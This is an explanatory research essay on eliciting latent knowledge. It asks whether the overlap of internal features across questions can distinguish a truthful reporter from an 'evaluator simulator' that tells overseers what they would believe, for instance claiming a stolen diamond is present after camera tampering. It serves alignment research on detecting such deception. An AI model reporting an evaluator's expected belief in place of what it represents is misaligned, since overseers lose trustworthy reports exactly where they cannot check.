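# Question-specific internal features as a test for truthful reporters and evaluator simulators

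## Two reporters that agree in training

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting an AI system to report what it internally represents about the world, including facts that the people questioning it cannot check. A system can get a perfect training score by learning to state either what it represents as true or what its evaluator would believe. Both strategies produce the same answers as long as the evaluator is right about every training question. After training, they give different answers on questions the evaluator would get wrong, which are the questions where people most need the system's help.

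One proposed way to tell the two apart is to look at the network's internal quantities, called features. An experimenter can find out which features an answer depends on. A model that reports what it represents as true should use different features for different questions, while a model that works out its evaluator's beliefs should reuse one shared set. The idea comes from work by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the nonprofit that named the problem. ARC's *ELK prize results*, a 2022 review of contest entries, states that the two kinds of model need access to different parts of the underlying predictor. The comparison across questions is an inference that goes beyond that claim.

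### The SmartVault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu introduced the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021) with an imaginary building, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond. The building has a camera and many other sensors and actuators. An AI system operates them because people do not know how to do so well enough to stop a sophisticated thief. The core of the system is a *predictor*, a model that takes the camera's footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts the footage that would follow. People judge whether forecast footage looks good, another model learns to imitate their judgements, and a search procedure picks actions whose forecasts score well.

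This arrangement rewards good footage, regardless of what happens to the diamond. A sequence of actions too complicated for anyone to follow might end with the diamond on its pedestal, a fake in its place, or a camera that still shows a diamond after a thief has taken the real one. The forecast footage can look identical in all three cases. Christiano and colleagues argue that the predictor must still represent the tampering somewhere, since otherwise it could not have forecast what the camera would show after it stopped showing the room.

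ARC's remedy is to add a second output branch to the predictor, the *reporter*, which shares the predictor's computation of what is going on and uses it to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" If the answer is no, the evaluators can reject the plan without understanding how the theft would happen. Cotra made the same point in the comments under ARC's announcement of the work, saying that the robber may use technology beyond human comprehension and the case still counts so long as people can understand the outcome.

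A wrong answer counts as a failure here only if the model understands the question, the answer is unambiguously wrong, and the model "knows" that it is wrong. The last condition is hard to define. As a working criterion, Christiano and colleagues propose that a model most likely knows its answer is wrong when it correctly predicts the observable consequences of an event but denies that the event took place.

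### What each reporter computes

To make the two kinds of reporter precise, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor uses a Bayes net, a graph whose arrows show which variables depend on which. The predictor fixes the values of the opening footage and the action sequence, computes a joint probability distribution over everything else, and uses it to forecast the later footage. The human evaluator also uses a Bayes net, but with different variables. After seeing the actions and all the footage, the evaluator infers likely values for those variables and uses the relevant ones to answer the question. Christiano and colleagues concede that no real network is this tidy. They use the simplification because they want a method that works in the worst case, so any method that fails on this simple predictor can be ruled out.

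The *truthful reporter*, also called the direct translator, starts from the predictor's completed inference. It computes the value of each of the evaluator's variables from some of the predictor's variables. Suppose the predictor has a variable for every point in space, recording what is there, while the evaluator has one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack". The truthful reporter searches the points for the diamond, sets the evaluator's variable to match, and answers from that variable.

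The *evaluator simulator*, also called the human simulator, takes from the predictor only the opening footage, the actions and the forecast of the later footage, which is all the evaluator would have to go on. It then reproduces the evaluator's inference from this material and answers with what the evaluator *would* believe, whereas the truthful reporter answers with what the evaluator *should* believe. The simulator's answer leaves out anything else the predictor has worked out about the room.

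A case from the Alignment Research Center's review shows when the two reporters give different answers. A robber puts a screen in front of the camera that plays a film of the room with the diamond in it, then steals the diamond behind the screen. The robber tries this repeatedly, raising the screen faster each time, first in one second, then in half a second, then in a quarter. On the first nine attempts, the camera catches the screen on its way up. On the tenth, the screen rises entirely between two frames.

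| | Attempts 1 to 9 | Attempt 10 |
|---|---|---|
| What happens to the diamond | The robber takes it | The robber takes it |
| What the footage shows | A screen going up | An undisturbed room |
| Truthful reporter: "Is the diamond in the room?" | No | No |
| Evaluator simulator: "Is the diamond in the room?" | No | Yes |

The tenth attempt is a *diverging case*, an input where what the predictor represents as true differs from what the evaluator would believe. No one could tell from the first nine answers alone which reporter had produced them.

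The forum post *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* describes a simulator as a reporter that reasons for itself, much as a person would, instead of consulting the predictor. It argues against reading the word "simulator" to mean a machine that is out to please. On this view, the two reporters differ in structure but not necessarily in their goals. The post adds that a reporter could reason for itself in ways that are not quite human and still answer every question a human can. There are therefore more than two candidates, and ruling out an exact copy of the evaluator's reasoning would not by itself establish that a reporter is truthful.

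### Why the training data cannot decide

Evaluators can label only the questions they can answer. Christiano and colleagues therefore imagine training the reporter on scenarios in which a weak AI runs the SmartVault and any tampering is obvious. Both reporters answer every question in this data correctly, so they have the same loss, the error score that training is meant to reduce. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters to lower the loss, could therefore produce either one. The outcome will depend on something other than the labels, perhaps on which reporter is simpler to build on top of the predictor, and that may not be the truthful one. If the predictor's concepts are very different from human ones, translating them may be harder than simulating the evaluator.

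Errors in the labels make the problem worse because training then favors the evaluator simulator. When the evaluator mislabels a scenario, the simulator gets full marks for reproducing the mistake, and the truthful reporter is penalized for its correct answer.

Collecting harder data can rule out some reporters that imitate a human observer, but not all of them. A person could operate the SmartVault, try to fool an observer, and then label the scenario using the operator's better knowledge. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could find by looking. The operator thinks of three and exploits one. The observer thinks of three others, finds that nobody has used them, and concludes that all is well. A reporter that imitates this observer gets the answer wrong, so training will penalise it. But a reporter could also imitate an idealised observer who checks all hundred.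 That reporter matches the operator's labels, but still fails when the SmartVault's AI exploits some fact about transistors that no human understands. Christiano and colleagues find similar counterexamples when AI assistants extend the humans' understanding, and when the humans adopt the best world model that a search can find for them. They conclude that "leveraging information beyond the behavior seems necessary", and go on to consider penalties on how a reporter computes its answers.

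In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) apply the distinction from the imaginary vault to language models and argue that the gap between what a model represents and what it says is now an empirical matter. They cite earlier findings that models can often estimate whether their own answers are correct, and that signals in a model's internal state can predict whether a statement is true even when the text it has written is misleading. These findings make it more plausible that a model holds information a truthful reporter could translate. They don't show which reporter training produces, because an evaluator simulator can use a predictor that holds the same information.

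### The impossibility theorems

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turned the informal argument into theorems. They describe the training environment with a causal influence diagram, a graph whose nodes stand for facts about the world, the agent's decisions and the reward, and whose arrows show causal influence. The agent receives a question about a variable Y and gives an answer D.

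An answer D = y is *truthful* if Y really has the value y. It is *honest* if y is the agent's own best guess, meaning that for every other possible value ŷ,

Pr_A(Y = y | what the agent observes) ≥ Pr_A(Y = ŷ | what the agent observes),

where Pr_A is the probability according to the agent's model of the world. Their example is a football referee who relies on linesmen with an accuracy of 99 per cent. When the linesmen slip and the referee repeats their call, the referee is honest but not truthful. The terms can confuse here, because the truthful reporter of the SmartVault, which states what the predictor represents as true, is in this vocabulary an *honest* agent. The difference shrinks as models improve: Friedl and colleagues prove (Theorem 4.1) that, in suitable environments, honest and truthful answers coincide for a sufficiently capable agent whose observations are enough to determine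 Y.

An *evaluator simulator* is an agent that answers with the evaluator's best guess about Y. This is a broader name for Christiano's human simulator, because the evaluator could also be an automated check.

Both main theorems concern robustly capable agents, which earn the highest expected reward under every distribution of situations in question. Theorem 5.1 covers an evaluator who makes *learnable* mistakes during training. A mistake is learnable if the agent's best guess about the evaluator's verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. The reward is 1 for agreeing with the evaluator and 0 otherwise, so the best policy is to give the verdict the agent expects from the evaluator. Every agent that is robustly capable in training is therefore an evaluation simulator. Random mistakes that the agent cannot foresee do not have this effect.

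Theorem 5.2 concerns an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some outside it. The proof compares two reward functions, one that rewards the answer most likely to be true and one that rewards the answer the evaluator would give. They favour exactly the same policies throughout training, but opposite policies where the evaluator errs. Friedl and colleagues illustrate this with an engineer who labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect. Even if every label is right, a model may learn to predict either correctness or the engineer's opinion, and only code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice would show which it had learned. The theorem's conclusion is that a training strategy *indifferent* between robustly capable agents may therefore output the evaluation simulator.

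The theorem depends on the strategy being indifferent between two agents, meaning that, for all the developers know, its algorithm may output either one. The conclusion follows almost immediately from that condition. It establishes that training could produce a simulator, but the theorem does not estimate how often this would happen. The theorem is useful because it shows that a solution needs some basis other than reward for preferring one capable agent to another. Evidence from a model's internals could provide that basis, since two agents that behave alike in training may compute their answers differently. Friedl and colleagues offer no such method, but they list feedback from interpretability, the study of what goes on inside networks, among the work they would like to see.

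Inspection is less useful under Theorem 5.1. If the evaluator's mistakes are learnable, none of the top-scoring agents is honest, so inspecting them could expose a simulator but not find an honest alternative. The developers would have to correct the feedback or accept an agent that scores below the maximum.

Friedl and colleagues also assume that the developers and the agent share the same set of variables. This excludes the mismatch between the predictor's concepts and the evaluator's that worried Christiano and colleagues. The impossibility result still holds, so the mismatch cannot be the only cause of the problem. But the assumption also removes a difficulty that anyone examining a real network will face, which is that none of its internal quantities is labeled "diamond".

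### Inside a network

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers from the list before it. These numbers, called *activations*, change with every input. If a trained predictor represents the theft of a diamond, it does so in some pattern of activations.

A *feature* is a measurable internal quantity of this kind. It may be a single neuron (one number in the list), a direction in activation space (a weighted combination of many), or a unit of a sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network that represents a layer's activations using many units, only a few of which are active at a time. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by researchers from many laboratories, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out that the field has no satisfying formal definition of a feature, and that single neurons tend to respond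 to several unrelated things. The number of features behind an answer therefore depends on which kind of quantity is counted.

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read a piece of information from a network's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the model may make little use of it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on BERT, an early language model, in which other researchers removed linguistic properties from the activations and measured how much worse the model became at predicting words. A probe's accuracy on a property did not correlate with how much the model's performance depended on that property.

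Removing something in this way is called *ablation*. The experimenter deletes a feature, often by setting it to zero, runs the rest of the network, and observes whether the output changes. If it does, the output depended on that feature, at least for the inputs tested. In the SmartVault, a probe for tampering could succeed whichever reporter the training had produced, because the predictor represents the tampering in either case. Ablation could distinguish the two reporters, because erasing the features that represent the theft while holding the forecast footage fixed should change the truthful reporter's answer about the diamond but not the evaluator simulator's.

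## Why the two should use different features for different questions

To erase the features that represent a theft, experimenters must first find them among unlabeled features. They can avoid this problem by comparing a reporter's answers to several questions. The comparison requires knowing which features each answer depends on and how many of those features two answers share, but not what any feature means.

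### The dictionary argument

The reason to expect a difference comes from Christiano and colleagues, who liken the truthful reporter to a dictionary that matches nodes in the predictor's Bayes net (the variables in its graph) with nodes in the evaluator's. It might report that the diamond is present if the predictor's 38th and 187th nodes have the same value. This test works only if those two nodes represent the right things, such as the location of the diamond and the location of the pedestal. Every other concept in the evaluator's net has similar requirements. If someone rearranged the predictor's nodes, the truthful reporter would produce gibberish. The evaluator simulator would still work as long as the nodes for the opening footage and the forecast footage stayed the same, because it needs only those nodes.

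Christiano and colleagues use the dictionary to compare how one reporter would perform with many different predictors, in order to penalize reporters that work with too many of them. Their argument also suggests how one reporter would handle many different questions, though they do not make that comparison. If the diamond question uses nodes 38 and 187, a question about the lock on the door should use other nodes, while the simulator uses the same footage for both. This extension to questions is an inference, and it holds only under conditions that the dictionary picture assumes.

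An appendix to the same work comes closer to a comparison across questions. It replaces the vault with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its neighbors are alive, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbors comes alive, and every other cell is dead. The predictor models this world cell by cell. The humans see only counts of live cells in large blocks of the grid, and they think in terms of a short list of objects, such as one of size 5 that moves diagonally. Every question has the form "What is the probability that a given location contains a given object at a given time?"

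The truthful reporter looks up the pattern of cells that corresponds to the object in the question. It then takes each history of the grid to which the predictor assigns some probability, and checks whether the pattern appears at the location and time in the question. Its answer is the total probability of the histories in which the pattern appears. The simulator instead extracts from each history the counts that the humans would see, and passes only those counts to a procedure that infers which objects the humans would believe in. It uses the question only afterwards, to look up the object, location and time in those beliefs. The truthful reporter therefore reads different features of the predictor for different questions, while the simulator reads the same counts for every question.

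### Location, amount and variation

Arguments of this kind support three claims that are easy to confuse. The first two are that the reporters read different parts of the predictor and that one reads more than the other. The third, which is the only one the proposed test concerns, is that the truthful reporter reads different parts for different questions, while the simulator reads the same parts for every question.

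According to the Alignment Research Center, the two reporters need access to different parts of the predictor. The simulator needs the observations, while the truthful reporter needs the upstream intermediate results that the predictor uses to work out what the camera will show. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a robber who puts a fake screen in front of the camera and leaves with the diamond, after which the screen rips. The truthful reporter can say that the diamond is gone once the predictor has worked out that the robber takes it, but the simulator can't answer until the predictor has worked out whether the rip will show on film.

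Even this difference has exceptions. Christiano and colleagues also describe a robber who tampers with the camera beforehand and will carry out the theft only if nobody can detect it. After the tampering, the evaluator is certain to see nothing wrong, although the robber may or may not take the diamond. A reporter could then work out the evaluator's belief from upstream nodes, without reading the forecast footage. Where a reporter reads also doesn't determine whether it uses different features for different questions, since a truthful reporter might read the same set of upstream nodes for every question.

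The claim about amount is harder to make precise, because a reporter can compute a lot while reading little. Christiano and colleagues say that a simulator needs more computation, since it has to work through the evaluator's whole net to settle one simple question, whereas the truthful reporter can just look the answer up. But the simulator does most of this work in its own copy of the evaluator's net and reads little from the predictor. The truthful reporter may read far more and do little with each item. Christiano and colleagues point out that if the predictor's net has 10¹³ nodes, almost any question might require looking at many of them. In the Game of Life, the truthful reporter has to match every cell of an object's pattern, so it has to read more for larger objects. The Alignment Research Center's review of contest entries also considers cases in which simulators depend on far fewer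 activations than truthful reporters. Since either one may use more features, counting the features behind a single answer cannot identify the truthful reporter.

The closest thing to a direct statement about variation is in the same review, which discusses making a reporter depend on a small fixed set of the predictor's activations, with a separate set for each question. The hope is that for many questions such a set is enough to determine the answer. In the Game of Life, the set might be the cells around one location at one time. Christiano and colleagues make a related point about training a separate reporter for each kind of question. A truthful reporter that answers only questions about where diamonds are needs to represent facts about only a few human concepts, while a simulator would need the evaluator's entire model to answer even those questions well. This point is about what a reporter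 has to contain, which is not quite the same as what it reads. Neither source predicts that the two reporters would differ in how much they use the same features to answer different questions.

### A worked example

A small example with invented numbers makes the prediction precise. An experimenter asks three questions about the SmartVault: "Is the diamond in the room?", "Is the door locked?" and "Is the guard awake?" The predictor forecasts one observation relevant to each question: a film of the pedestal, a reading from the lock, and a film of the guard's desk.

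For each question, the experimenter lists the reporter's *dependence set*, which contains every feature whose alteration changes the answer by more than a chosen threshold. The *overlap* between two questions with dependence sets A and B is the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either:

overlap(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The overlap measure equals 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 if they share no features. Every reporter has to parse the question and produce an answer, whatever it does in between. In the example, four general features handle both steps for all three questions, so they belong to every dependence set.

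Under the dictionary argument, a truthful reporter might add two features specific to each question. For the diamond, these might record what is on the pedestal and whether it is genuine. For the door, they might record the position of the bolt and the condition of the hinges. Each dependence set then has six features. Any two sets share the four general features out of eight in total, so their overlap is 4/8, or 0.50. A simulator that always reads all three observations has the same seven features in every set, so its overlap is 1.00, and both results match the test's predictions.

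But a simulator could also be *selective* and read only the observation relevant to the question. Each set would then have five features, four of them shared, for an overlap of 4/6, or 0.67. Reading less does not make the simulator more honest. If a robber covers the camera with a film of an undisturbed room, the selective simulator reads the footage of the pedestal and answers that the diamond is there. It also fits the definition used by Friedl and colleagues, who define a simulator by the answers it gives, regardless of how it arrives at them.

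A truthful reporter can also depart from the dictionary picture. Some facts about the vault bear on all three questions, such as whether a break-in is under way, whether the power is on, and whether the alarm has gone off. Suppose a truthful reporter uses seven such shared features for every question and adds one feature specific to each question. Each set then has eight features, and any two sets share seven of the nine they contain between them, an overlap of 0.78.

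| Reporter | General + shared + specific features | Overlap | Overlap without the general features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful, separate facts | 4 + 0 + 2 | 4/8 = 0.50 | 0/4 = 0 |
| Simulator, all observations | 4 + 3 + 0 | 7/7 = 1.00 | 3/3 = 1 |
| Simulator, relevant observation only | 4 + 0 + 1 | 4/6 = 0.67 | 0/2 = 0 |
| Truthful, shared world state | 4 + 3 + 1 | 7/9 = 0.78 | 3/5 = 0.60 |

The simulator has the higher overlap in the first two rows, but the truthful reporter has the higher overlap in the last two. An experimenter who assumed that the reporter with the higher score was the simulator would therefore be wrong about the last two. Leaving out the general features does not fix this, because it widens the gap between the first two reporters from 0.50 to 1 but also widens the gap in the wrong direction between the last two, from 0.11 to 0.60.

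The table also shows that smaller dependence sets do not always overlap less. The selective simulator has the smallest sets of the four reporters, at five features, but its overlap is higher than that of the truthful reporter with six.

All four rows follow one formula. If a reporter has g general features, s further features that it uses for every question, and k features specific to each question, then

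overlap = (g + s) / (g + s + 2k).

The general features can therefore hide a real difference. With forty general features instead of four, the truthful reporter in the first row would have an overlap of 40/44, or 0.91, which is hard to distinguish from a simulator's 1.00 when the data are noisy.

Including general features can even change which of two reporters scores higher. Suppose a truthful reporter uses three features shared between two questions and three specific to each. With four general features included, its overlap is 7/13, or 0.54, which is below the selective simulator's 0.67, as the test predicts. Without them, its overlap is 3/9, or 0.33, and the selective simulator's is 0. An experimenter therefore has to decide which features count as general before looking at the result, because a choice made afterwards could produce whichever verdict the experimenter expected.

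### Does a simulator have to work out everything first?

How a real simulator works out the evaluator's beliefs determines whether it would resemble the second or third row of the table. According to *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which announced the contest, the simulator infers everything except the observations. If it must finish all of this inference before answering any question, it might seem bound to use the same features each time.

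A reporter can compute something without its answer depending on it. The simulator that Christiano and colleagues describe fills in the evaluator's whole net but answers only from the relevant nodes. If it works out what the evaluator would believe about the guard, but ignores the result when asked about the diamond, altering that result leaves the diamond answer unchanged, so the belief about the guard is outside the dependence set for the diamond question. The truthful reporter also answers only from the relevant nodes, so at this last step both reporters use different features for different questions. Any difference in overlap must come from what each reporter used to fill in the evaluator's nodes.

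The simulator's answers will share features if the evaluator's beliefs about different matters rest on the same evidence. Christiano and colleagues give an example of this, although they use it to show how a simulator's answers might look inconsistent. In the example, some innocuous-looking pattern of actions, such as repeatedly accessing one location in memory, helps corrupt the camera. The predictor has learned this, and when the pattern occurs, it assigns a 49 per cent chance to the SmartVault tampering with the camera and an independent 1 per cent chance to it stopping the robber. The footage therefore looks fine about half the time.

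The evaluator does not understand the pattern and initially considers tampering and a successful defense equally unlikely. When the footage looks fine, one of the two must have happened, so the evaluator divides its belief evenly between them. Averaged over all cases with this pattern of actions, the simulator reports a 25 per cent chance of tampering and a 25 per cent chance that the diamond is safe. It reports a 0.5 per cent chance of both, whereas two independent events with those probabilities would occur together about 6 per cent of the time. Both of the simulator's answers depend on how the same footage looks, and evidence for one explanation counts against the other. The truthful reporter can take its two answers from separate parts of the predictor. The test's prediction therefore looks sound for this pair of questions.

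Other pairs of questions are less favorable. The evaluator may learn nothing about the lock from the film of the guard's desk, or about the guard from the lock's reading. A simulator could then perform the complete inference from every observation, and its answer about the guard would still depend only on the film of the desk. Its dependence sets would match the selective simulator's. Even in the Game of Life, where the inference procedure takes all the counts at once, changing a count in one corner of the grid may not affect what the humans believe about an object in the opposite corner. Complete inference therefore produces the selective simulator's pattern of dependence, without any special design, whenever the evaluator's beliefs are largely unrelated to one another.

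The prediction looks weaker still if the evaluator's model is drawn as a *question net*. This net has a node for every question a person could think of asking, and each node holds that person's beliefs about the answer. The arrows into a node come from the simpler questions that must be settled first. A reporter's own question net contains the evaluator's questions and others that no person would ask. For each question X, it can contain one node for X itself and another for "How would a human answer X?" The truthful reporter outputs the value of the first node, and the simulator outputs the value of the second. Both reporters may contain both nodes, so they differ only in which one they output. This kind of simulator reads a new node for every question, as a truthful reporter does. If each adds one such node to the four general features, both have an overlap of 0.67.

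A large network would plausibly contain ready-made nodes of this sort. Christiano and colleagues note that a predictor already needs a good model of human behavior, and that a reporter trained jointly with it would almost inevitably reuse that model. They mostly set this possibility aside because they think a reporter that models humans on its own is the harder problem for the methods they consider. The reuse matters a great deal for a test based on overlap, since it undermines the dictionary argument's premise that a simulator reads only the footage. They also mention that someone searching a network for its knowledge of the diamond might find a "human thinks there is a diamond" neuron by mistake, and suggest that one might rule it out by looking at its relationships to other neurons.

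Following those relationships backward could restore some of the expected difference. The nodes for what a human would say about the diamond and about the door may both depend on earlier nodes, such as what the footage shows or how carefully the person watches it. Including these earlier nodes increases the simulator's overlap, but it also increases the truthful reporter's overlap, because the diamond's position and the door's condition both depend on what the robber does and on the SmartVault's sequence of actions. Far enough back, every answer from either reporter depends on the same inputs. The test can work only at a stage in between, where the predictor has already separated the facts about the diamond from the facts about the door, but the simulator still draws both answers from common evidence. The argument does not guarantee that a network has such a stage.

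In the question net, a reporter could also output the node for X on some questions and the node for the human's answer on others. Averaging over all pairs of questions would combine the two behaviors into one intermediate score. An experimenter would be more likely to notice the mixture by looking at the scores for individual pairs.

### What the prediction assumes

For the truthful reporter, the prediction assumes that the predictor stores different facts in different places, and that each fact's place stays the same across inputs. The Alignment Research Center calls a reporter *local* if each of its answers depends on a fixed set of the predictor's variables, and doubts that truthful reporters can be local in general. Its counterexample is a predictor that keeps a list of claims about the world in some internal language. A fact's position on the list may depend on the order in which the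 predictor detected things, or on essentially random details.

On any one input, the fact about the diamond and the fact about the door occupy different positions on the list, so the two answers may depend on different features. Over many inputs, each fact will occupy every position at some point. An experimenter who pooled the inputs before comparing the questions would therefore find that both answers depend on the whole list, and would wrongly conclude that the reporter uses the same features for both. Computing the feature overlap for each input and then averaging would avoid this mistake, although a truthful reporter that has to search the list may still use the same search features for every question.

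The prediction also assumes that truthful answers depend mostly on separate facts and only a little on facts they have in common. In *ELK contest submission* (2022), Krakovna, Varma and Kumar instead treat the truthful reporter as a lossless projection of the entire world model onto human concepts, in a proposed architecture where the predictor has to rely on the reporter's output to make its predictions. Such a reporter translates everything at once, whatever the question. Each answer could still depend on a narrow part of the translation, for the same reason that a simulator's can. But features that bear on many questions, like the break-in feature in the last row of the table, would clearly be useful in a reporter built to summarize the whole state of the world.

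How much the features behind two truthful answers overlap also depends on which questions the experimenter asks. Christiano and colleagues imagine a network with one neuron for "diamond in room at 10 minutes" and another for "diamond in room at 11 minutes", with a large weight between them. Altering the earlier neuron would change the answers to both questions, so even a truthful reporter would show a high overlap on this pair. The questions therefore need to concern facts with few causes in common. To detect a simulator, they also need to be questions an evaluator would settle by looking at the same evidence. The questions about tampering and the safety of the diamond are a good pair in this respect. The questions about the guard and the lock are a poor pair because, although the facts are separate, an evaluator would settle them with different evidence.

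The assumption about the simulator has the least support. It requires the simulator to reconstruct the evaluator's beliefs from common evidence, rather than read them off ready-made nodes or use only the evidence relevant to each question. Nothing in the training described so far rewards this. A simulator that reads only the relevant evidence gives the same answers as one that reads everything wherever the extra evidence would not have changed the evaluator's mind, so the two have the same loss on those questions. Any pressure toward reading less would favor the selective simulator.

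## Measuring which features an answer depends on

Calculating an overlap requires a list of the features each answer depends on. The basic method for finding them is to change one feature while the network runs, leave everything else alone, and record how much the answer shifts. The result depends on the choice of feature, replacement value and input, and a poor choice can make the experiment miss features that matter or include ones unrelated to the question.

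### Patching one feature

*Activation patching* replaces a feature's value with the value it takes on another input. The experimenter needs two inputs, such as x, in which the diamond is on its pedestal, and x′, in which it has gone. The network first runs on x′, and the experimenter stores the feature's value, f(x′). The network then runs on x, but with the stored value written over the feature, and the later layers compute an answer from the altered activations. Let S be a score for the answer, such as how strongly the network prefers "yes" to "no". The effect of the patch is

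effect(f) = S(x with f set to f(x′)) − S(x).

*AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) uses this definition to judge faster approximations. If the score is 3 on x and −1 after the patch, the effect is −4, so with a threshold of 1 the feature belongs in the question's dependence set. Experimenters usually average effects over many pairs of inputs. Taking the absolute value of each effect first is safer, because otherwise a feature that raises the score on half the pairs and lowers it on the other half could appear to have no effect.

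The formula has a standard interpretation in causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that estimates how much of a cause's influence on an outcome passes through an intermediate variable. Here the cause is the change of input from x to x′, the intermediate variable is the feature, and the outcome is the score. If the score on x′ is −2, the total effect of changing the input is −5. Patching keeps the input at x but gives the feature the value it would have had under x′, so it measures the *indirect effect*, the influence that passes through the feature. In this example, the indirect effect is −4. The indirect effects of different features may not add up to the total effect, because features can interact.

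Patching every feature is expensive, since each one needs its own run of the network. Kramár and colleagues' example is Chinchilla 70B, a language model with 2.7 billion neuron values to test on a prompt of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). *Attribution patching* estimates all the effects at once:

estimate(f) = (f(x′) − f(x)) × ∂S/∂f.

The gradient ∂S/∂f is the rate at which the score changes as the feature changes, measured at f(x). Estimating the effect of every feature takes two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which computes the gradients. Kramár and colleagues suggest then patching only the features with the largest estimates. Patching rules out features that the estimates wrongly included, but it cannot recover a feature whose estimate was wrongly close to zero.

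### What to put in the feature's place

Setting a feature to zero can give a very different result from patching it, which means replacing its value with one from another input. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers. Zeroing twelve selected neurons cut the model's margin in favor of the right answer by 27 per cent, while zeroing twelve random neurons had almost no effect. Replacing the selected neurons' values with those from other capital questions also had almost no effect. Their values barely changed between questions, with a median deviation of 0.12 against a median size of 2.53. The answers depended on a nearly constant signal that carried no detectable information about any particular city.

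Zeroing would put neurons like these in the dependence set of every question, which would increase the overlap for both truthful reporters and evaluator simulators. Patching with values from similar questions leaves them out, so it is better for this test, which concerns the information an answer uses rather than the processing that any answer needs.

### Choosing the features

A probe cannot identify the dependence set, because the answer may not depend on the information the probe reads. For example, a layer might hold two numbers, t for whether the diamond is there and b for whether the footage looks normal, while the rest of the network computes its answer as 0 × t + 1 × b. A probe could recover t perfectly, yet patching t would not change the answer. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) gives this weakness as a reason to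 prefer explanations that researchers can test by intervention.

Neurons are convenient to patch but poorly suited to measuring overlap, because two answers can share a neuron without sharing any information. An experimenter can instead use a sparse autoencoder and patch the few units that are active on a given input. This also reduces the number of patches. Kramár and colleagues cite early autoencoders in which 10 to 20 units were active for a layer of 500 neurons. However, the units never reproduce the original activations exactly, so patching only the units misses any information in the part they fail to reproduce.

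*Attribution graphs* show how the units feed into one another on a particular prompt, which helps researchers choose among them. To build a graph, researchers train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. The transcoder takes the input to each of the network's MLP blocks (the parts that contain the neurons) and predicts the output of that block and later blocks. Each active unit becomes a node, and each edge shows how much one unit contributes to another or to the answer. *Error nodes* represent what the transcoder failed to reproduce. The units with the strongest connections to the answer are candidates for the dependence set.

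Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tried this on GPT-2 Small, an early language model, using a transcoder with 589,824 units. The prompt was "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which the model should complete with a later year. Earlier researchers had found neurons that suppress years before the starting year and promote years after it. As expected, the graph led to units that respond to large numbers. But the highest-ranked unit promoted much the same years whatever the starting year, and could promote 62 when the war had started in 90. The units were relevant, but they did not divide up the computation the way the neurons did. An experimenter would still have to patch the candidates in the original network before counting them.

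### Choosing the inputs

Patching can reveal a dependence only on something that differs between the two inputs. In ordinary training cases, the truth and the evaluator's belief always change together. Let t be 1 if the predictor represents the diamond as present and 0 if not, let b be 1 or 0 according to what the evaluator would believe, and suppose that a reporter's score is

S = αt + βb.

A truthful reporter has α = 1 and β = 0, and an evaluator simulator has α = 0 and β = 1. If t and b are always equal, the score is (α + β)t, which equals t for both reporters. Patching would still identify features that affect the answer. But every feature that tracks the truth in these cases also tracks the belief, so the experimenter could not tell which one a feature represents.

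A stronger design varies the truth and the belief independently, which takes four cases. ARC's proposals don't include this design, which is inferred from how patching works.

| Case | Diamond | Footage | Truthful reporter: "Is the diamond in the room?" | Evaluator simulator: "Is the diamond in the room?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Present | Diamond on pedestal | Yes | Yes |
| B | Gone | Diamond on pedestal (faked) | No | Yes |
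| C | Present | Empty pedestal (faked) | Yes | No |
| D | Gone | Empty pedestal | No | No |

Ordinary training contains only cases A and D. Cases A and B differ in the truth but not in the evaluator's belief, so an experimenter can run the reporter on A and patch in features from B. Some of these patches should move a truthful reporter's answer toward "no", but none should move a simulator's. Cases A and C differ only in what the evaluator would believe, so some patches from C into A should move a simulator's answer toward "no", but none should move a truthful reporter's. Repeating the procedure for the lock and the guard identifies which features carry the truth and which carry the belief for each question. The experimenter can then compute the overlaps separately for truth and belief.

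All four cases are needed because a reporter may combine the two kinds of information. If it answers "yes" only when the diamond is present and the footage looks right, its score is t × b. Changing either t or b then changes the answer when starting from A, but changing only one of them does not change it when starting from D, where both are 0.

The design has two serious limits. If the experimenters can construct case B, they can ask the reporter about the diamond and check whether it answers wrongly. Patching therefore adds information only if the features it identifies play the same role in cases where nobody knows the truth. The design also varies only one evaluator's belief, so a reporter that simulates an observer perceptive enough to spot both fakes would still pass as truthful.

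### Redundancy and saturation

Even with well-chosen inputs, patching one feature at a time can miss a dependence. Suppose two features, a and b, hold copies of the same fact, and the score is max(a, b) with a = b = 1. Removing either one alone leaves the score at 1, so neither feature enters the dependence set, even though removing both lowers the score to 0.

Reversing the direction of the patch solves this problem. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *noising* from *denoising*. Noising puts a value from the altered input into a normal run and tests whether a feature is necessary. Denoising puts a normal value into a run on the altered input and tests whether the feature is sufficient. If both copies start at 0, restoring either one raises the score to 1, so denoising finds both. But denoising misses features that work only together. If the score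 is min(a, b), restoring one feature does nothing while the other is still 0, although removing either from a normal run changes the answer. Patching in both directions catches both cases.

Missing features can raise or lower an overlap score. If two answers share six features and each has two more of its own, their overlap is 6/10, or 0.60. If four of the shared features are copies of one another, noising identifies only the other two, and the measured overlap drops to 2/6, or 0.33. If instead each answer's own two features are copies of each other, noising identifies only the six shared ones, and the measured overlap rises to 1.

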